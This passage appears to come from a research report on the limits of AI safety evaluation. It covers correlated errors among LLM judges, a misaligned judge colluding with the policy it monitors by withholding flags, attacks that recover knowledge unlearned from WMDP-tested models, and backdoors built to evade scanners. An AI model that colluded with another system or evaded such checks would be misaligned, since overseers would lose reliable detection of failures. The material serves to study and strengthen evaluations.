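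A detector can also lose its independence when its results are used to select a system. Xiang and colleagues compared six settings for the nudity model partly by the second evaluator's results. This can't have biased the outcome much, since five of the six settings produced at most one flagged case in 118 under TINA+. But if a team tunes its method against an evaluator for months, that evaluator is no longer independent.

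### Judges that make the same mistakes

A system and its detector can also have the same blind spots even if neither was fitted to the other. For example, if a language model gives a wrong answer that the judge would also give, the judge will mark it as correct.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models in pairs on one set of 14,042 four-choice questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. If a judge were wrong on half of the questions that a model gets wrong, it would pass 30% of the model's errors at the measured rate, compared with 17% if their wrong answers matched only by chance.

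Some of this agreement has an obvious source. A Llama model that can read images chose the same wrong answer as the text model it was built from 97% of the time. But a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Part of the reason may be that some questions have an especially tempting wrong answer, but the consequence for an evaluator is the same.

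In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark free-text answers from a range of models without seeing the correct solutions. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge rated its small relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as 71% correct and the larger Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although Llama had scored 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions. All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. Preventing a model from judging itself is therefore not enough to avoid this bias.

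Evaluators often respond by using several detectors, but these may miss the same failures. If each of two detectors misses a share *m* of failures and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

**share missed by both = m² + ρ·m(1 − m)**

If two detectors each miss 20% of failures and their misses are independent, 4% of failures will get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.39, about 10% will.

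The correlation makes little difference for a system that was never trained against either detector. The pair's sensitivity is 90% instead of 96%, and the upper bound after 3,000 clean trials rises only from 0.104% to 0.111%. But if the developer removes every failure that at least one detector catches, the correlated pair leaves two and a half times as many failures as the independent pair, and neither detector can find those that remain.

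The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items. Kohli summarised the overlap in the judges' errors as an effective number of votes:

**n<sub>eff</sub> = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)**

Here *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges and ρ = 0.391, the formula gives 2.18, which means their average error varies about as much as that of two independent judges. Adding more judges of the same sort would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

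The items that every judge got wrong matter more for a claim of absence than the effective number of votes does. There were 51 of them, and Kohli would have expected fewer than one if the errors had been independent. On 29 of the 51, all nine judges gave the same wrong answer, so an evaluator who flagged every item with a dissenting vote would still have missed those 29. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The 51 items were unusually contentious, since a third came from those on which people disagreed most, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

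Newer judges make fewer errors but share more of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three judges from three companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of answers. Each picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.41 independent ones. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

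The same is true of judges that look for harmful content. Before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful. Llama-Guard-3, a different safety classifier, missed 15 of those 30, when it would have missed about three if its errors were independent of Jev's. WildGuard missed 16 of them.

### A judge that withholds a flag

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also discusses judge-policy collusion, in which a misaligned AI judge sees bad behaviour by the system under supervision (the "policy") and chooses not to report it. Measured error rates would then be weak evidence of the judge's reliability, because the judge might report failures honestly whenever it suspected a test.

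The evaluator does have one advantage, because the judge can protect the policy only by staying silent about almost every failure. Flagging even half of them would probably be enough to train the behaviour away or expose the policy. Planted failures are therefore a useful test, as long as the judge cannot tell them from real ones. The paper suggests making them by changing real outputs only slightly. It also proposes using an earlier, trusted model as the judge, or one that tests have shown to be incapable of such a strategy. Rewording the outputs and removing irrelevant details before the judge sees them would make it harder for the judge and the policy to coordinate.

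These measures can fail if the real failures have a feature that the planted ones lack. They also do not quantify the judge's miss rate.

### Keeping a detector out of training

Accidental collusion is easier to deal with. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends using different techniques to check a system than to train it. A held-out detector, one that had no part in building the system, can at least provide a warning with little extra work. Suppose one catches 80% of each kind of failure in the worked example. Its flagged rate would fall 10-fold, from 8.8% to 0.88%, while the training detector's fell 66-fold. This gap shows that the training detector has lost much of its sensitivity.

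A held-out detector won't reveal the problem if it has the same blind spot as the training detector, as Qwen3Guard seems to have had for answers that open with a refusal. A stronger model may not solve this. In the Jev experiments, human reviewers labelled ten confidently passed answers as harmful, and GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them. Ten borderline answers are a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the most capable judge available will catch what the training judge missed. Lee and colleagues recommend two outside judges and a human audit.

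Pairing a leading judge with a weaker one can leave fewer shared errors than pairing it with another leading judge. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open models. If a leading judge errs on 8% of cases, adding a second leading judge with the same error rate and an error correlation of 0.56 leaves about 4.8% of cases on which both err. Adding a small judge that errs on 34% of cases, with a correlation of 0.07, leaves about 3.6%, by a version of the formula above that allows unequal error rates. But the small judge would raise many false alarms, so people would have to check its flags.

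A held-out detector stays independent only until the developer acts on its results. If the developer retrains the model because of what the detector found, the model starts to be fitted to that detector too. A developer who expects many rounds of training should reserve at least one detector for the final check.

### What an ensemble can and cannot fix

Another remedy is to train against several detectors and average their scores, so that the system cannot benefit from the quirks of any one detector. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But all members still shared some errors, and the language model exploited them.

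*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother during training, but eventually the reward kept rising while the model solved a smaller share of the problems, as also happened with a single evaluator.

Afrin and Shihab explain why averaging has a limit. Write each judge's score as the true quality, plus an error *c* that all judges share, plus an error *u* of its own. If these errors are independent of each other, the variance of the average error of *J* judges is

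**Var(c) + Var(u)/J**

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. Disagreement among the judges depends only on *u*, so judges who agree closely can all be wrong.

An evaluator cannot measure *c* from the judges' scores alone. Suppose the judges rate an answer at 8, 8 and 9. Its true quality may be 8, with small errors, or it may be 3, with every judge about five points too generous. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs something outside the ensemble, such as human labels or a program that checks the answer. That reference must be accurate, because random noise in it looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Two references with independent errors can remove this distortion, but two related language models would be a poor choice.

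In the experiments, ensembles helped a little. A small model wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and the judges picked one. Five judges together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. They also overstated the chosen answer's quality by less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly beat the plain average in choosing correct answers. Kohli likewise found that better voting rules recovered at most 11% of what his panel lost to shared errors.

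Afrin and Shihab also derived a guaranteed limit on the error of the chosen answer. Estimated from 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too wide to be informative, and they calculate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. The guarantee holds only if the judges' errors stay within known limits as the search goes on. Developers would most want the guarantee when they train a system against the judges for a long time, but such training can break this condition.

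### Fresh labels after each round of training

The most direct remedy is to have people label outputs from the current version of the system. In the worked example, if the detector's sensitivity were still 87% after training, people who checked 500 randomly chosen unflagged outputs would expect to find 0.1 failures. Because sensitivity has fallen, they should find about five, and the chance that they find none and overlook the change is under 1%. The labelling would take an afternoon and would reveal a sevenfold error in the reported failure rate.

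The sample has to be new and come from the unflagged outputs. Labels from before training, however many there were, would have given only the detector's sensitivity before training. Kim and colleagues similarly advise calibrating a judge separately for each model it assesses.

Like any random check, this one requires many samples when failures are rare. People would have to inspect about 30,000 outputs and find no failures to show a failure rate of at most 0.01% without relying on the detector. Borderline failures are also a problem, because annotators who disagree as often as those in the Jev audit cannot settle what the detector missed. The developer should therefore write down what counts as a failure before labelling starts and report how often the annotators disagreed.

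## Is the knowledge gone or only silent? Evidence from unlearning

Developers who try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model usually adjust their unlearning method until the model scores close to 25% on the WMDP exam and still does well on general knowledge. This means they select the model with the same exam they later cite as evidence. A score near 25% could mean the knowledge is gone, or it could mean the knowledge is still in the model but no longer appears in its answers. Since 2024, several teams have tried to find out which is true. For the best-known methods, they mostly found that the knowledge was still there, but some of their tests could have taught the model the answers.

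### What a score near 25% can mean

WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026). Evaluators usually count the letter from A to D with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a refusal doesn't hide it.

A model that answers C to every question gets about a quarter of them right, so a score near 25% doesn't show that a model is guessing. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, gave ten unlearned models 100 harmless biology questions, preceded by solved examples of the same kind. Eight of the ten scored exactly 25. Random guessing would produce exactly 25 correct answers only about 9% of the time. The eight models had therefore almost certainly settled on a single letter, so their scores are not evidence of what they know.

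An average can also hide two kinds of behaviour. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method published with the exam, scored 30.2% on biology. It answered in the required form on only 37% of the questions, scoring 39% on those and 25% on the rest. When the questions were reworded or padded with filler text, the overall score stayed between 28.5% and 33.4%, so these changes alone recovered little accuracy.

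Small samples add to the uncertainty. A score of 25 out of 100 has a 95% interval from about 17% to 35%, and a model whose true score was 35% would still know 13% of the answers and guess the rest. With all 1,273 biology questions, the interval is only 2.4 points either side. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested six unlearned models on 100 of these questions. One model scored 26% on the sample but 35% on the full set, so from the sample alone its knowledge would have seemed to be gone.

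The exam also covers much that is missing from the texts developers use for unlearning. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any of the longer words in each correct answer appear in those texts. For cybersecurity, only 46.1% of the questions had a match, and many of the matches were coincidences. A model could therefore forget everything in the texts and still score well above 25%.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) notes that evaluators have mostly used multiple-choice questions to judge whether capabilities were removed, though users ask for written answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much added text it took to get a right answer from three versions of Zephyr-7B: the original, one unlearned with RMU, and one unlearned with NPO, which trains a model to make unwanted answers less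 likely. When the models chose among four letters, slightly fewer right answers could be obtained from the unlearned versions than from the original. When they had to write the answer out, more right answers could be obtained from the NPO model than from the original.

### What RMU changes

Each layer of a language model turns the text into lists of numbers, the model's internal activity. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, trains on a collection of dangerous texts and a collection of harmless ones. For a dangerous text *x*, it pushes the activity *h* at one layer toward a fixed random list of numbers *u*, multiplied by a strength *c*. For a harmless text *y*, it keeps the activity close to that of the original model, *h₀*. Training minimises the average of

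**‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²**

where α sets how much weight the harmless texts get.

This formula does not require the model to lose any facts. The model can satisfy it by recognising a dangerous topic and passing noise to the later layers, leaving the weights that store the facts mostly unchanged. Li, Pan and colleagues designed RMU to defend against attackers who can only send prompts, so this is not a failure by their own standard.

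### Tampering with the model

If the facts are still in the weights, an evaluator may be able to recover them by changing the model's weights or internal activity, which researchers call model tampering. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tampered with the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B. For comparison, they also tested an NPO version and one with ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions.

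| Test | RMU | NPO | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading the answer from an inner layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Cancelling one direction of activity per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Training on 5 dangerous examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Training on 10 harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

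The 64.7% result is the best evidence that RMU had left the knowledge in place, because it involved no training. The team found the directions by comparing the average activity of the original and unlearned models, and those averages are unlikely to contain the answers to 1,273 questions. The ten harmless examples can't have taught many of those answers either. (Feng and colleagues mistakenly describe the five dangerous examples as harmless.) Reading answers from an inner layer found almost nothing in the same RMU model, so an evaluator who looks inside a model can also miss the knowledge.

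The result here also depended on how strong the search was. When Diamant and colleagues later ran the optimised-text attack on the same RMU model, they reached only 36%.

Che, Casper and colleagues proposed tampering with models as a more rigorous way to evaluate their capabilities, and tested it on eight methods of removing capabilities. According to Feng and colleagues' summary, further training tends to recover at least as much of a removed capability as prompts do. So if a competent attempt at retraining recovers nothing, an evaluator has some reason to expect that prompts nobody has invented yet will fail too.

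### Testing on facts left out of the retraining

Retraining a model on dangerous material can teach it what it had lost. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to avoid this. They call a fact removed if a different fact would have left the same weights after unlearning, except for chance differences. For example, nobody should be able to tell from the weights whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Formally, the mutual information *I(U(θ); Y)* between the weights after unlearning, *U(θ)*, and the answer, *Y*, is zero.

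They first made a model unlearn a set of independent facts, then retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for the exam. If the facts really are independent, the 628 cannot teach the other 157. Any improvement on the 157 then means that the model still held them and that retraining removed whatever was blocking the answers. The measure is

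**recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining**

where both accuracies are on the held-out facts.

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU. This counts only versions that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other subjects. Guessing inflates the rate. If the original model scores 65%, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 38%, and a rate of 88% means regaining about 80% of the accuracy above chance.

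Unlearning looked more robust when the facts were made-up birthdays that the team had added to the model through further training. Benchmarks built on invented facts may therefore make an unlearning method look better than it is.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also tests on held-out facts, and compares methods at points where they had the same score before retraining. Without matched scores, a method that had unlearned less would have less to regain, and its small gain could be mistaken for robustness.

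### A model that never had the knowledge

Held-out facts solve the problem only if learning some of them doesn't help with the others. Feng and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, a small model that could not know the answers because it was released before TOFU existed. After they trained it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions, it did significantly better on questions it had not seen, probably because it had picked up patterns in how the correct options were written. An evaluator who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model would have taken it for returning knowledge.

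Recovery after further training therefore shows retained knowledge only if a model that never had the knowledge recovers less, or more slowly, under the same training. This control requires training a second model without the relevant data, which takes a lot of compute for a language model but little for a small image classifier. Two studies of image classifiers show how much the control matters. Both used networks that sort pictures into ten classes and had unlearned one of them. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, adjusted only the last layer and used no real pictures. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, rebuilt the missing class from five pictures.

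| Model | Accuracy on the class after relearning, Dehghani and colleagues | The same, Ha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class (control) | 33% | 59% |
| DELETE | 95% | 84% |
| SalUn | 81% | 95% |
| Boundary Shrink | 70% | 73% |
| Learn to Unlearn | 59% | 22% |
| Negative Gradient | 57% | 3% |
| SCRUB | 33% | not tested |

The control recovers a good deal because a network that can tell dogs from horses already has much of what it needs to recognise cats. DELETE's 95% is therefore a sign that it kept some knowledge of the class, but SCRUB's 33% is not. Learn to Unlearn and Negative Gradient score above the control in one study and well below it in the other. A model that learns a class less well than one that never saw it has probably suffered some damage. The control's score also varies with the set-up. When Dehghani and colleagues repeated the five-picture test on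 their own retrained models, the models averaged only 10.5%.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes such a control for language models. It trains unlearned models on the TOFU questions they were supposed to forget and compares them with a model retrained without those questions. The paper's method resisted relearning more than three older methods did, but less than the retrained model did.

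A study that asks for facts nobody could guess can partly do without a control. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) measured whether an unlearned model again wrote particular keywords about the invented authors. In one case, training on harmless text about the same topic restored none of the keywords, but a few updates on harmless text with similar sentence structure did restore them. Unless that text contained the keywords, the model must have kept them through unlearning. An evaluator who retrained the model only on text about the same topic would have missed this.

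Łucki and colleagues had no model that had never learned the answers to use for comparison. Feng and colleagues suspect that even optimised text could have put answers into the RMU model. A string of 100 word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, enough to list the answers to 55% of the biology questions, which takes about 1,430. But Łucki and colleagues optimised the string on six questions, so the search did not use the answers to the others. Their critics' objection about format is stronger, because with the optimised text the model reached 53.9% when choosing letters but only 26.3% when it had to write the answers.

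### How quickly the knowledge comes back

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained models treated with ten earlier safeguards and varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They counted the steps until a model scored above 60% on the biology questions, and stopped after about 510 steps.

| Model | Score before retraining | Steps at a rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> | Steps at 10<sup>−5</sup> | Steps at 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
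|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | not reached (55.8%) | 30 | 23 |
| TAR, built to resist retraining | 29.0% | not reached (30.7%) | 66 | 66 |
| Trained on filtered data | 40.8% | not tested | not reached (47.6%) | 126 |

An evaluator who used only the lowest rate would have concluded that TAR works. At higher rates, none of the earlier methods held out.

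This is a serious result for anyone who relies on these safeguards, but reaching 60% does not show that a model had kept its knowledge. Even the original model needed some training to reach 60%, and the model trained on filtered data reached it too. The number of training steps is more informative, since the RMU model needed less than a fifth as many as the filtered model. However, the filtered model comes from a different family, so part of the gap may be unrelated to the filtering.

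Slow relearning is also weak evidence of absence. Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, rescales some of the weights and adds layers that cancel the rescaling, so the model's answers stay practically the same but further training breaks the model. If a developer applied SpecDef to a model that had unlearned nothing, the model would still contain every fact and pass the relearning test. Rosati and colleagues also prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo any method of this type by making the model larger.

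A model can also fail to relearn because unlearning has ruined it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version, which differed from the original model mainly in how it processed hazardous text, regained 27 percentage points. Versions whose processing of ordinary text had also changed a lot regained little, because their general behaviour had collapsed.

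### Searching with the answer in hand

Rybak and colleagues achieved the highest recovery from prompts alone. They used another language model to rewrite each of 100 biology questions up to 4,220 times, guided by the probability the unlearned model assigned to the correct answer's letter. The search succeeded on a question if any version made that letter the most probable. The six unlearned models scored 21% to 32% on the original questions and 31% to 93% with the search.

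The 93% is weak evidence of retained knowledge. The rewriting model knew the right answer, and nobody ran the same search on a model that had never learned the subject. If such a model picked a letter at random for each new version of a question, it would get at least one of ten versions right on 94% of the questions. The original Llama-3-8B scores only about 69% on the biology exam, so some of the 93% is probably not recovered knowledge.

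The rewriting model was instructed not to reveal the answer but could still hint at it. Diamant and colleagues dropped a similar method from their tests because it kept putting clues in the prompts. In one of Rybak and colleagues' published examples, the rewritten question has a different meaning from the original. But the search got only 31% and 33% from two of the models, so it cannot always make a model give the right answer. Running the search on the models from *Deep Ignorance*, which were trained without most of the hazardous texts, would show how much it can produce without the knowledge.

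### Damage to safe knowledge nearby

Unlearning could also pass the exam by destroying the model's knowledge of a whole subject. Developers check for this with MMLU, but few of its questions are close to the hazardous topics. Diamant and colleagues therefore had a language model write 100 safe questions on neighbouring topics in biology and another 100 in cybersecurity. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score by only one point on MMLU and three points on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, but its score on the neighbouring biology questions fell from 98% to 47%.

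A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions but not the biology ones. The original models got 98% to 100% of the biology questions right, so the correct options may have been easy to spot. Still, a drop of 51 points on 100 questions is far too large to be due to chance. The drop also fits how RMU works, since a model that scrambles whatever resembles a dangerous topic will scramble some harmless biology too.

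The same test suggests another explanation for RMU's best result. On Llama-3-8B, the strongest attack raised the RMU model's biology score only from 25% to 28%, which Diamant and colleagues describe as robust erasure. But the model's score on ordinary high-school and college biology had fallen from 75% to 38%, and its score on the neighbouring questions from 100% to 26%. It may have resisted the attack because it had lost much of its ability to answer any biology questions.

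### When suppression is enough

A company that serves its model through a website can argue that it doesn't matter whether the knowledge is gone. Its users can't retrain the model or edit its internal activity, so the company only has to stop them from extracting the knowledge with prompts. It could do this by leaving the weights unchanged and putting a filter in front of the model. Łucki and colleagues mention a method that does this and outperforms RMU, but they left it out of their tests because it doesn't remove any knowledge from the model.

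The reply is sound, but prompts can defeat some suppression. Diamant and colleagues tested ELM, which trains a model to avoid words that would show expertise in a subject. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the biology score to 27%. A multi-turn conversation, with no access to the weights, raised the score to 54%. Putting ordinary school and college biology questions and their answers before each exam question raised it to 56%, and a student could do this by accident. RMU was much more robust on the same model, with scores of at most 31% under the two prompt-only attacks.

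Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can tamper with the model, and suppressing knowledge offers little protection. Even real removal would not be permanent, since an attacker with suitable data can teach the model the subject again. The developer can then claim only that restoring the knowledge would take a certain amount of data, computing power and skill. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model through its website faces a similar problem, because fine-tuning on ten harmless examples was enough to undo most of RMU's effect.

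## Can a defect be hidden from every examiner? Evidence from backdoors

Someone who tests an unlearned model at least knows which questions to ask, but a buyer who checks a downloaded model for a backdoor doesn't know what triggers it or what the model will then do. The attacker chooses both so that ordinary tests will miss them.

A nudity detector misses pictures by accident, but an attacker who has read about a scanner can design a backdoor to evade it. Cryptographers have proved that, under certain assumptions, a backdoor could evade every scanner, including those not yet invented.

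### Four ways to scan a model

The oldest approach tries to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse (2019) does this for image classifiers. For each class, it calculates the smallest change that would make the model put pictures of other things in that class. A backdoor is a shortcut to the attacker's chosen class, so that class should need an unusually small change. Neural Cleanse flags the model if one class needs a much smaller change than the others. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) notes that this method works well against triggers confined to a small patch but can miss those spread across the whole picture.

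Other scanners read the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, from November 2026, subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each word piece. The raw ranking is nearly useless, since the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so the method measures how far each score lies above the average for a handful of clean models. One test model agreed with users' wrong answers whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 word pieces.

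Scanners can also look at a model's internal activity while it runs. Microsoft's scanner, for example, checks the model's attention. MIA, a scanner for object detectors (models that find and label objects in a picture), measures disagreement between the part of the model that proposes regions and the part that labels them.

The last approach compares the suspect model with a clean one. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) begin training a harmless new backdoor into both. They report that a model with an existing backdoor learns another more easily, so its error on the new one starts lower. But a buyer who already has a trustworthy model of the same quality has little need for the suspect one.

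### Scores on planted backdoors

Researchers test scanners on collections of clean models and models they have backdoored themselves. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a collection of 288 object detectors for *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*. They varied the trigger's pattern, size and position, and kept only backdoored models on which the attack worked. All the attacks were scene-level, meaning one trigger affects objects all over the picture. The table shows the accuracy of three scanners on one type of detector, Faster R-CNN, trained on two photo datasets, VOC and COCO.

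| Effect of the trigger | ODSCAN, VOC / COCO | MIA, VOC / COCO | DistScan, VOC / COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports objects that are not there | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 97.2% / 91.7% |
| Model overlooks objects | 50% / 50% | 88.9% / 77.8% | 100% / 94.4% |
| Model mislabels objects | 50% / 50% | 86.1% / 58.3% | 91.7% / 100% |

ODSCAN, a 2024 scanner that reconstructs triggers, flagged none of the 216 backdoored models in the collection. Half the models in each test were clean, so it scored 50%, no better than chance. It was built on the assumption that a trigger turns one particular kind of object into another, which was false for the scene-level attacks. It also searches only for patches of a single colour, and some of the triggers, such as a chessboard pattern, had more than one.

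Even the better scores are slightly inflated, because Wang and colleagues set each scanner's threshold to whatever gave the highest accuracy on the models under test. With 18 backdoored and 18 clean models, a scanner that assigned random scores would average about 59% accuracy this way, so MIA's 58.3% is no better than chance. On the attacks that add objects, MIA gave practically every backdoored model a lower score than every clean one. Its scores separated the two groups almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction, so a scanner that flags only high scores would find nothing.

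DistScan, the team's own scanner, compares how often a model predicts each class on clean pictures with how often that class appeared in its training data. Its accuracy averaged 97% over all settings, but it depends on careful tuning. Doubling its cut-off for ignoring low-confidence predictions, from 0.0005 to 0.001, lowered its accuracy on the Faster R-CNN models for COCO from 95% to 68%. The probability that a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one fell from an average of 0.97 to 0.87 when the team tried the scanner on further attacks and types of detector.

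The weight-based scanner for language models identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in its main test. If these successes were independent, the 95% lower limit on its sensitivity would be 81%. But the 14 models share only six trigger phrases, and if success depends on the phrase, the lower limit is 61%. The models were also small, with at most half a billion parameters. A changed learning rate caused two false alarms in a test with only six clean models. Rescaling eliminated both, but zero false alarms in six models is still compatible with a false positive rate of 39%.

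The same paper reports an attack on its own method, in which the attacker knows the formula and trains the model to keep the trigger's score low. The attack evaded the scanner on both phrases tested, and the backdoor still worked every time. The weights still contained evidence of the trigger, which ranked first in at least one of the places that the scanner reads. A scanner that reported the top candidate from each place would have found it, but nobody has measured how many false alarms that would cause.

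A positive result from this scanner can also mislead. In one model from the paper, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after every weight that the scanner reads was restored to its original value. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but the scanner still ranked its trigger first. The scanner reads a trace left by training, and a model can have that trace without a working backdoor.

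TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gives scanners clean example pictures and statistics about each model's training data, which a buyer may not have. According to the weight paper, the programme concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models when there are reference models to compare them with, and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". The paper also cites a weight-based detector that separated clean from backdoored models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance. This is discouraging because the models people most want to check are even larger.

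Microsoft's scanner has the best published record on language models. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, which puts the 95% lower limit on its sensitivity at about 76%. The test included 13 clean models, so its false positive rate could be as high as 21%. If the risk of a backdoor is one in 100 before the scan, a clean result lowers it to about one in 800 at the observed sensitivity of 88%, but only to about one in 400 at 76%.

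### Catching the trigger in use

A company that cannot rule out a backdoor can still try to notice when somebody uses it. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this for language models that fill in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. Their detector hides each word of the prompt in turn. It treats a word as suspicious if hiding it greatly changes the predicted answer and the word is unlikely given the surrounding text. The detector caught 99.3% of prompts with a trigger, at a false positive rate of 5%, while the best rival caught 54.8%.

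That is an impressive result, but triggers are rare in ordinary traffic. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger, the detector will wrongly flag about 50,000 prompts for each one it catches. A company that blocks every flagged prompt would reject about one harmless prompt in 20.

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, asked a text classifier for a short reason along with its label and checked whether the words of the reason appeared in the input. In their main tests, this beat every other detector they tried. They then considered attackers who also train the model to give convincing reasons. Extra checks only partly countered these attackers. Detection during use also supports a narrower claim, about what gets past the detector rather than what is in the model.

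### What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

Papers on backdoors often call an attack undetectable because it got past a few named scanners. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the word an exact meaning, borrowed from cryptography, which can be pictured as a game. A referee secretly tosses a coin to decide whether an honest developer trains a model with an agreed algorithm or an attacker produces one with a backdoor. An examiner then receives the model and has to say which it is.

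Let *s* be the probability that the examiner flags a backdoored model and *f* the probability that the examiner flags an honest one. The backdoor is undetectable if every examiner who uses an efficient method has

**|s − f| ≤ negl(λ)**

Here λ is a security parameter, a size that the attacker can increase, much as longer keys make a code harder to break. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. The function negl(λ) is negligible, meaning that as λ grows, it eventually falls below 1/λ, 1/λ² and every other fraction of this form. The examiner's chance of guessing correctly is ½ + (*s* − *f*)/2, which is practically one half.

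These are a scanner's sensitivity, *s*, and false positive rate, *f*, and the definition makes them equal for every efficient scanner. A clean scan therefore gives no information about whether the model has a backdoor. The Rogan-Gladen correction cannot help, because it divides by *s* − *f*, which is zero. A scanner might detect 95% of planted backdoors of another kind, but that figure would not apply to these backdoors.

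The definition has two main versions, which differ in what the examiner may see. In the black-box version, the examiner can only send inputs and read the outputs. The corresponding theorem says that an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in the result of any training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. An examiner who also has the weights may be able to see that something is wrong with such a model, but still cannot feasibly find a single input on which it misbehaves. Adversarial search therefore fails along with random sampling. (The trigger that Srivastava's bound for skilled testers assumes is of this sort.)

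In the white-box version, the examiner has the complete model, including every weight. The paper proves that undetectable backdoors exist here too, but its proof covers only two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random features. In 2026, Choudhary and colleagues extended the notion to pretrained image classifiers of the kind people download.

The theorems rule out a scanner that works on every model, and therefore any general way to certify that a stranger's model is clean. They do not cover other kinds of backdoors, and they do not rule out detection by an examiner with unlimited computing time. They also define "undetectable" by comparing the attacker's model with the output of a specified training algorithm, so the term has no exact meaning unless someone has said how an honest developer would have trained the model.

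### Would a break in cryptography help?

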